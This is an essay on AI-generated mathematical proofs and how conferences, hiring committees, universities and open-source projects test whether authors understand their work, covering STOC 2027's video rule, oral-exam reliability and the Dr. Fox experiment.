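*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, November 2026) explains how to correct the difference with small, rapid oscillations called pulses. A pulse's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, which need not average to zero. For example, cos x averages to 0, but cos² x averages to 1/2. The pulses can therefore push on the vortex without changing its average speed much. Pulses of the right size and direction cancel the part of the difference that would become infinite. After repeated corrections, only a smooth force remains.

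The two papers together run to more than 280 pages, much longer than the original, and Lei and Ren state that they claim no original mathematical contribution. Their third paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), does make one. It is dated 27 November, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. It replaces an infinite series of corrections to the vortex with a finite construction, and solves for the corrections to the pulses together instead of one round at a time. It also proves a new result, that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid is already moving in the right way.

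People who can replace parts of a proof and prove more with it have clearly understood a lot. They could not have done this if OpenAI had withheld the proof until its own staff could explain it. The simplified version is still over a hundred pages of difficult analysis, and only specialists will be able to judge how readable it is. But by the end of November, people had learned something from the proof.

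### What these two cases leave out

Both problems were famous, so experts had good reasons to study the solutions. Few of the other results that OpenAI released in October will attract anyone like Lei and Ren. In August, many of the AI-generated proofs in the Erdős problems database still had no expert to vouch for them. Authors who rely on strangers to explain their work may wait a long time, and Tao's rule gives them a reason to explain it themselves.

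Both cases also raised questions about credit, which Tao's rule covers and Lean can't check. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine who explained the unit-distance proof, complains that OpenAI's paper doesn't cite closely related earlier work. A human author who left out such work would probably not have known about it, but an AI model has in some sense read all of it.

The Navier–Stokes dispute was more bitter. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his and Alpöge's progress and then adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this account, though OpenAI's proof used a similar method. Both methods draw on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing ways to make related equations break down.

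An author can credit earlier work properly only if she knows which ideas her proof uses and where they came from. This is one of the best arguments for the rule, and it applies even to a proof that has passed every check. But the unit-distance case shows that outsiders can supply missing references if they can read the proof.

### Labels, credit and registries

Some milder proposals would keep much of the benefit of Tao's rule without withholding any results. The simplest is to publish unexplained results with a label, as MacMahon did in 1916. Acuaviva and Acuaviva want people to label unverified material unmistakably, and they have done something close to this themselves. ChatGPT gave them two quite different proofs of one of their theorems. They checked one and put it in the paper, and posted the other on their website, saying they had not yet fully verified it.

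A label could also mark a proof as correct but unexplained and list the steps its authors can't account for. This would reward honesty that a strict rule might punish. But authors lose almost nothing by adding a label, so it gives nobody much reason to find the explanation.

Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* that a good "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what people now get for solving an open problem. Such an explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?" It introduces a definition only once readers can see what problem the definition solves, whereas a proof usually starts with definitions. It may also start from a natural idea that turns out to be wrong.

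Sawin does some of this in his comments on the unit-distance proof, where he starts with the obvious approach and shows why it fails. To make the idea more precise, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty roughly by the shortest list of hints that lets an expert reconstruct it. For the unit-distance problem, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample" and later include a hint to try larger and larger number systems. A motivated explanation would show readers how they could have come up with each hint themselves.

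Sanderson admits that no program will ever check such explanations the way Lean checks proofs, but he thinks referees can check whether an explanation makes clear where each new idea comes from. He also points out how little credit this work gets now. Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a book of expert introductions to the subject, and said that winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on such projects. Lei and Ren's first two papers are the kind of work that more credit would encourage. This proposal deals with the problem Cohn described, that cleaning up a proof brings less credit than finding it, without punishing anyone for releasing a result. It would take a long time to work, though, because hiring committees and prize juries would have to change their habits.

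A registry of checked proofs could start much sooner. Tao lists one called Palomar. A registry can record the exact statement of a theorem, the formal proof and the checks it has passed. Other mathematicians could then cite the theorem without claiming to understand its proof. Someone would still have to confirm that each formal statement means what its title suggests, and a registry of unexplained proofs could easily become the "Mathslop" that Bessis predicted.

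These proposals work better together. Suppose an AI system proves a minor theorem in algebra, Lean accepts the proof, and the person who prompted it can't explain it. Tao's rule alone would keep the result out of journals, perhaps permanently. With a registry, other people could start using the theorem that week, and they would see from its label that nobody had explained it. A graduate student who later worked out why the theorem was true could publish her explanation as a separate paper and give the talk on it herself.

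## How understanding is tested and how well the tests work

A rule that authors must be able to explain their results needs a way to test whether they can. In autumn 2026, a leading theoretical computer science conference began trying such a test on well over a thousand papers. Universities and software projects face the same problem, and psychologists have some older evidence about how easily confident speakers can fool an audience or themselves.

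### The STOC 2027 rules

In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) write that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. They expect that such authors often couldn't explain their results or say what to try next. They fear too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers from people who don't know the conference's standards, and talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

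The programme committee, which has 99 members, voted for these rules after long debates:

1. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
2. Authors must give their names, and all of them must be human.
3. Authors must post the paper publicly before the deadline.
4. An author must record a video of about 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work.
5. Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI, though not help with grammar or minor editing.

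The rules support one another, since authors who appear on video can't easily stay anonymous, and reviewers can show a public paper to an AI system without leaking anything. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, anyone who needs an exception can write to the committee's chair.

Submissions to STOC rose despite the limit of five papers. The conference had received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027. On 3 November, the day after the deadline, STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions. The final number may be lower, because the conference treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors did not upload a video by 16 November.

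STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a talk covering the problem and why it matters, the main ideas of the proof, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. The speaker has to be visible. AI may help with the slides and with organising the talk, but a person must give it. A plain recording of a video call is good enough, and only the reviewers will see it.

The two documents differ on how much the video matters. The policy paper describes the submitted paper as the main thing under evaluation, while the video instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", without considering its technical merits. These statements are compatible if the video can only count against a paper, but that still gives a lot of influence to material the organisers call supplementary.

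Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, either. Watching all 1,665 once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each committee member. That is feasible, but many reviewers will probably skip videos they don't think they need. The organisers expect the videos to be most useful when someone suspects that AI wrote a paper and that its authors don't understand it. So one poor talk may lead to a rejection while another goes unnoticed. The rule may therefore do more to discourage people from submitting work they can't explain than to catch those who do.

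The biggest weakness of a recording is that nobody can interrupt it to ask questions. The speaker can write a script, or have AI write one, read it from a screen beside the camera and try again after every mistake. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) is enthusiastic about the recorded talks that STOC has requested from accepted authors since 2020. She spends half a week making each of hers, and finds that they reach many people but lead to less conversation than a talk in person. Authors whose papers are accepted will normally present to a live audience in Atlanta in June 2027, but the committee will have decided by 1 February.

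### Early reactions

Until those decisions arrive, nobody can say whether the videos changed any of them. Reactions so far have mostly concerned disclosure. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, imagines four authors. One used AI to polish prose, another to shorten proofs, and a third to answer questions he had thought of himself. The fourth got both the questions and the answers from AI. As Gasarch understands the rules, STOC won't hold any of this against them, so they have no reason to lie. But if so, he can't see what anyone is supposed to do with the information.

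Disclosures of AI use could help reviewers decide which videos to watch. But authors who admit relying on AI would then face closer scrutiny, which gives others a reason not to disclose it. Similarly, Fortnow, writing on the blog *Computational Complexity*, expects that once hiring committees judge people by their disclosures, people will write them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, nevertheless wants every journal and conference to require detailed disclosures, and thinks academics should treat them as part of the research rather than a chore.

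In August, before STOC's organisers explained their rules, *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposed sorting papers by how much AI had contributed. The classes would cover papers written without AI, with minor help from it, with AI in the role of a co-author, and with AI as the main contributor. Only authors in the last class would have to declare that they understood the paper well enough to present it and answer questions. This applies the requirement where authors' understanding is most in doubt, but an author could avoid it by understating what the AI did, whereas STOC's video rule applies to everyone.

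Other theorists doubt that rules like these will be enough. Omer Reingold of Stanford compares his colleagues to mourners who have moved from denial to bargaining (Reingold, 2026, *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*). He considers the strain on publishing urgent, but warns against hoping that slightly different rules will let everyone's work stay much the same. On 4 December, Aaronson introduced Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) on his blog and asked theorists to fill in a survey on how FOCS, the other leading conference, should change.

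### Testing people instead of papers

A university that is hiring can spend a day with each of a few finalists, whereas a conference has to review hundreds of papers. In a published statement quoted by Fortnow, a group of theory faculty recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also recommend testing more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example through a "chalk talk", in which candidates explain their research at a board, or interviews with more mathematics.

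The date presumably marks the point after which a long list of papers is weak evidence about the person who wrote them. Limiting the number of papers also changes candidates' incentives. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees and funding agencies already judge applicants on a few attached papers, usually three, and that committees read them. A fourth paper then helps only if it is better than one of the other three, and a sensible candidate would not submit a weekend project with ChatGPT as one of them. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks institutions to announce such expectations in this year's job listings, which would let students prepare for them.

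The hiring statement seems a better plan than the STOC video. The questioners are experts, they can follow up on an evasive answer, and the candidate has chosen the work she wants to discuss. It can't help much with papers by people who aren't looking for a job.

### Software projects

Programmers met this problem earlier, because AI could write usable code before it could prove difficult theorems. Open-source projects let strangers propose changes, which volunteers called maintainers review. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) looked at 1,000 popular projects and found 118 with a policy on AI. Of these, 78% allow contributions made with AI, 51% require disclosure, and 74% require a person to oversee the work. Ghostty, a terminal program, has one of the strictest policies, under which people who can't explain what their changes do and how they affect the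 rest of the program "without the aid of AI tools" should not contribute.

The LLVM project, which develops tools for building compilers, lets contributors use whatever AI they like, but they have to read all of its output before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it during review. LLVM's maintainers call a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more work than the contribution is worth. They advise newcomers to start with changes small enough to understand fully. They also forbid using AI on the easy tasks set aside for beginners, because those tasks are meant to teach people. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* similarly expect authors to explain their changes in their own words.

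The Rust programming language project adopted a policy on LLM use for its main code in August. Nelson (2026), who wrote it, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that a polished contribution used to show that the contributor had put in effort and understood the code, but no longer does. Some contributors pasted reviewers' questions into a chatbot and sent back its replies. Nelson objects that a reviewer who wanted a chatbot's opinion could have asked one directly. In *Writing LLM-created code*, the Rust Project asks authors to be able to explain their change and its edge cases, the unusual situations in which code tends to break.

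Unlike the audience of a recorded talk, maintainers reviewing a contribution can ask whatever they like and keep asking for weeks. But they mostly ask in writing, so a chatbot can answer for the author. Nelson admits that parts of the policy are unenforceable, but hopes it will at least produce some data on whether people who use AI learn and come back. So far, the projects' policies are better evidence of what maintainers want than of what works.

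Lean's kernel checks every proof in Mathlib, but Mathlib's maintainers still require contributors to vouch for all the code they submit and to understand everything an AI wrote. Besides valid proofs, the maintainers want code that is general and easy to maintain, which the kernel can't check.

### The chauffeur and Dr. Fox

According to a popular story, Max Planck toured Germany after winning the Nobel Prize and gave the same lecture on quantum theory everywhere. His chauffeur heard it so often that he knew it by heart, and in Munich they swapped places. The chauffeur delivered the lecture perfectly. Then a physics professor asked a difficult question. The chauffeur replied that he was surprised to hear such an elementary question in a city like Munich, and that he would let his chauffeur answer it.

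The story is probably invented. Charlie Munger, the investor who made it famous in a 2007 speech to law graduates, called it apocryphal, and people also tell it about Einstein. It illustrates the weakness of the STOC video well, since the chauffeur could have recorded an excellent 30-minute video. But it makes questions look like a more reliable test than they are.

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment in which an actor posed as an expert and gave a lecture. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and he spoke about using game theory in the education of doctors. He had learned the material from a popular article. The researchers had coached him to be warm and funny, and to fill the talk with invented words, contradictions and remarks that didn't follow from one another. Eleven psychiatrists,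 psychologists and social-work educators heard him in person, and 44 other people later watched a recording. Most of their answers on a questionnaire were favourable. Nobody noticed the trick, and one person claimed to have read Dr. Fox's publications.

Unlike Planck's chauffeur, Dr. Fox took questions. He answered them with more double talk and got away with it because the audience knew a good deal about teaching but little about game theory. Live questions test understanding only if the person asking knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer and is willing to ask again, even if it seems rude.

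The experiment has well-known faults, including the lack of a comparison lecture and a questionnaire biased toward positive answers. In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students. These students also liked Dr. Fox, but when asked directly, they said they had not learned much from him.

STOC's reviewers are also much harder to fool than Dr. Fox's audience, at least in their own specialities. But with twice as many papers to assign, STOC may have to ask more of them to judge work outside those specialities, where a fluent speaker is more likely to fool them.

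### Authors who fool themselves

Authors who can't explain a proof may sincerely think they understand it, and most are probably not frauds like Dr. Fox. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale published a series of experiments on how well people judge their own explanations. In the first, graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. Then they wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick the lock. Their ratings fell as they did these tasks.

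People tend to overestimate how well they understand the workings of things such as zips, an error Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, the plots of films, or how to make a familiar dish. People can usually tell at once whether they know a capital, but they rarely try to explain a zip, so they seldom find out that they can't. Seeing how the parts fit together also makes it easy to feel that they know the rest.

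The participants were students thinking about household objects, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on researchers and their own AI-assisted proofs. But understanding a proof is much more like understanding how a lock works than like knowing the name of a capital city. The result is a good reason to be wary of Feige's declaration and the similar promises that software projects ask for, because an honest author may sign one and be wrong about how well they understand the work.

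The STOC video may be useful even if nobody watches it. An author who has to talk for 20 minutes about why a proof works may discover before the deadline that she doesn't know, and go back to the proof. An author who reads out an AI-written script loses that benefit.

### Asking the right questions

Fortnow once failed a test of this kind, though he had not used AI. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours working through a handwritten draft of an important proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him as he began to present it and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He felt he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

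An examiner who asked only about individual steps would have passed him, but Sipser found the gap in a minute. A good examiner therefore needs several kinds of question, including some that the speaker can't have rehearsed. A speaker can memorise the colouring argument that dominoes can't cover a chessboard missing two opposite corners, so an examiner could ask which single squares, when removed from a 9 × 9 board, make it impossible to cover the rest.

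A person who understands the argument will apply the same idea to such a board and see that it has 41 squares of one colour and 40 of the other. Dominoes cover equal numbers of each colour, so a covering is impossible whenever the missing square has the rarer colour. Somebody who has only memorised the argument will be stuck, because this board has no missing pair of corners.

Even basic questions can reveal that authors don't understand their own papers. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes an editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* who asked authors what problem they were studying, what a symbol meant and which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract, among other things. According to the report, they couldn't answer. This doesn't show how many authors would fail, but anyone who had worked on a paper for months should be able to answer such questions.

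### What is known about oral examinations

Universities have used oral examinations for centuries, with mixed results. The main problem is that a short conversation covers only a few topics, and a different examiner might have chosen others. Val Wass and her colleagues measured how much this matters in the membership examination of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners. Each of 896 candidates had two 20-minute oral examinations with different pairs of examiners, who planned their questions together. Only 41% of the variation in scores came from differences between the candidates. Another 32% came from the content of the questions, and the remaining 27% from the examiners and other error.

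These examinations were carefully organised, with four examiners per candidate, and the researchers estimated that doubling the time would make them considerably more reliable. However, they tested doctors on a whole profession, while an author has to answer questions about only one paper, so the result depends less on which topics come up. One reviewer's impression of a single talk could still easily be wrong.

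Examiners have become more interested in oral tests since students began handing in work written by AI. At New York University, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos noticed that students who had submitted polished assignments often could not explain basic choices in them. In late 2025 they had an AI voice agent examine 36 students about their projects for about 25 minutes each, at a total cost of 15 dollars. About 70% of the students who answered a survey agreed that the exam tested what they really understood, but 83% found it more stressful than a written one, and very few preferred it.

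At that price, questioning one author for each of STOC's 1,665 papers would cost about 700 dollars. Fortnow has suggested AI interviews for job candidates, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about them. The 36 students are far too few to show that an AI examiner judges people accurately, and a research paper is harder to examine than a class project. But AI examiners do weaken the usual objection to live questions, that no committee has the time.

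### AI coaching

A speaker on a video call can get help without anybody noticing, whereas the chauffeur had to turn to Planck in front of everyone. In early 2025 Chungin Lee, a student at Columbia University, built a program that displayed AI-written answers on his screen during online job interviews, and said he had used it to get an offer from Amazon. Columbia suspended him, and he then founded a company that sold a similar tool. A few months later Google's chief executive said the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews.

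Hidden help from a device is a serious problem for any remote test, whether a person or an AI system asks the questions. An examiner can watch for pauses and glances away, but honest people also pause and look away when they think. Meeting in the same room, with a board and no devices, is much safer, but it is easier to arrange for a university with five finalists than for a conference with authors on every continent.

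Before the test, an author might ask an AI system to play a hostile referee and question her every evening for a month. If she only memorises the answers it gives her, a new question should reveal that she doesn't understand the proof. But if it makes her work out the answers until she can deal with questions she hasn't seen, she has learned the proof and ought to pass, and the examiner doesn't need to know how she did so.

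### How many rejected authors would understand their work

Even a fairly accurate test can reject many people who understand their work. Nobody has measured pass rates for a test like STOC's, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the speakers for 900 of 1,000 papers understand the work, and the test passes 90% of the speakers who understand and 20% of those who don't.

| | Pass | Fail |
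|---|---|---|
| Understand their work (900) | 810 | 90 |
| Don't understand it (100) | 20 | 80 |

The test achieves the organisers' aim by reducing the share of speakers who don't understand their paper from 10% to about 2.4% (20 of the 830 who pass). But 90 of the 170 who fail do understand their paper, so more than half of the rejections are mistakes, even though the test passes about nine in ten of the people who understand.

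This is because far more speakers understand their papers than don't. If 400 of the 1,000 speakers didn't understand their papers, the same test would wrongly reject 60 people and rightly reject 320, so only 16% of the rejections would be mistakes. A reviewer therefore can't tell how much a failed test means without some idea of how common the problem is, and nobody knows how common it is at STOC.

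Testing only suspicious papers would help if reviewers were good at telling which papers to suspect. Rust's policy warns reviewers against guessing from the writing. Nelson writes that "style is not evidence" and that reviewers with doubts should report them privately instead of accusing anyone.

A safer remedy is to give everyone who fails a second test with a different examiner. If the two results were independent, 81 of the 90 who understood would pass the second test and nine would still face rejection, but 16 of the 80 who didn't understand would also pass. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, because someone who failed from nerves may well be just as nervous the next week.

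### Nervous speakers and second languages

A test of explanation also measures how well people talk. Some mathematicians who understand their work thoroughly go blank in front of an audience, or need an hour to answer a question properly. Mark Huxham and his colleagues randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or in writing. Those who spoke got better marks on average, and the researchers found no group of students that did worse for having to speak, although students tended to be more nervous about oral tests. The study can't rule out that oral tests put a few very anxious people at a disadvantage, because their lower marks might not show up in an average.

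Language is probably a bigger problem, since most of the world's researchers didn't grow up speaking English. In 2023 Tatsuya Amano and his colleagues published a survey of 908 environmental scientists in eight countries. Some groups of non-native speakers needed nearly twice as long as native speakers to prepare a talk in English, and many avoided giving talks because of the language. Listeners may also be unfair to people with foreign accents. In 2010 Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported that people found trivia statements slightly less believable when spoken in a foreign accent, though later attempts to repeat this had mixed results.

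If authors who understand their work pass 90% of the time in their first language and 80% in a second, their chance of being wrongly rejected doubles from 10% to 20%. These rates are also illustrative, but a small difference in fluency could easily have an effect this large when reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

STOC's format is easier on people who are nervous or working in a second language. A speaker can record the talk in pieces, practise the difficult sentences and take longer than 30 minutes. Any author may present, so a shy mathematician can leave the talk to a co-author. But these features also make it easier for someone to present a result without understanding it. Live questions would expose that person, but they would also make the talk harder for nervous and second-language speakers. Sole authors have to give the talk themselves in either format.

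Examiners can reduce the conflict by ignoring grammar and hesitation, rephrasing a question that the speaker hasn't understood, letting her answer with a formula or a drawing, and talking to her privately instead of in front of a crowd. Some software projects already separate language from understanding. LLVM allows contributors to use AI to translate their descriptions, and Rust welcomes messages in any language. A conference could let authors answer in their own language if a reviewer speaks it, or provide an interpreter. An AI interpreter would be cheaper, but the examiner would have to be sure that it translated the answer without improving it.
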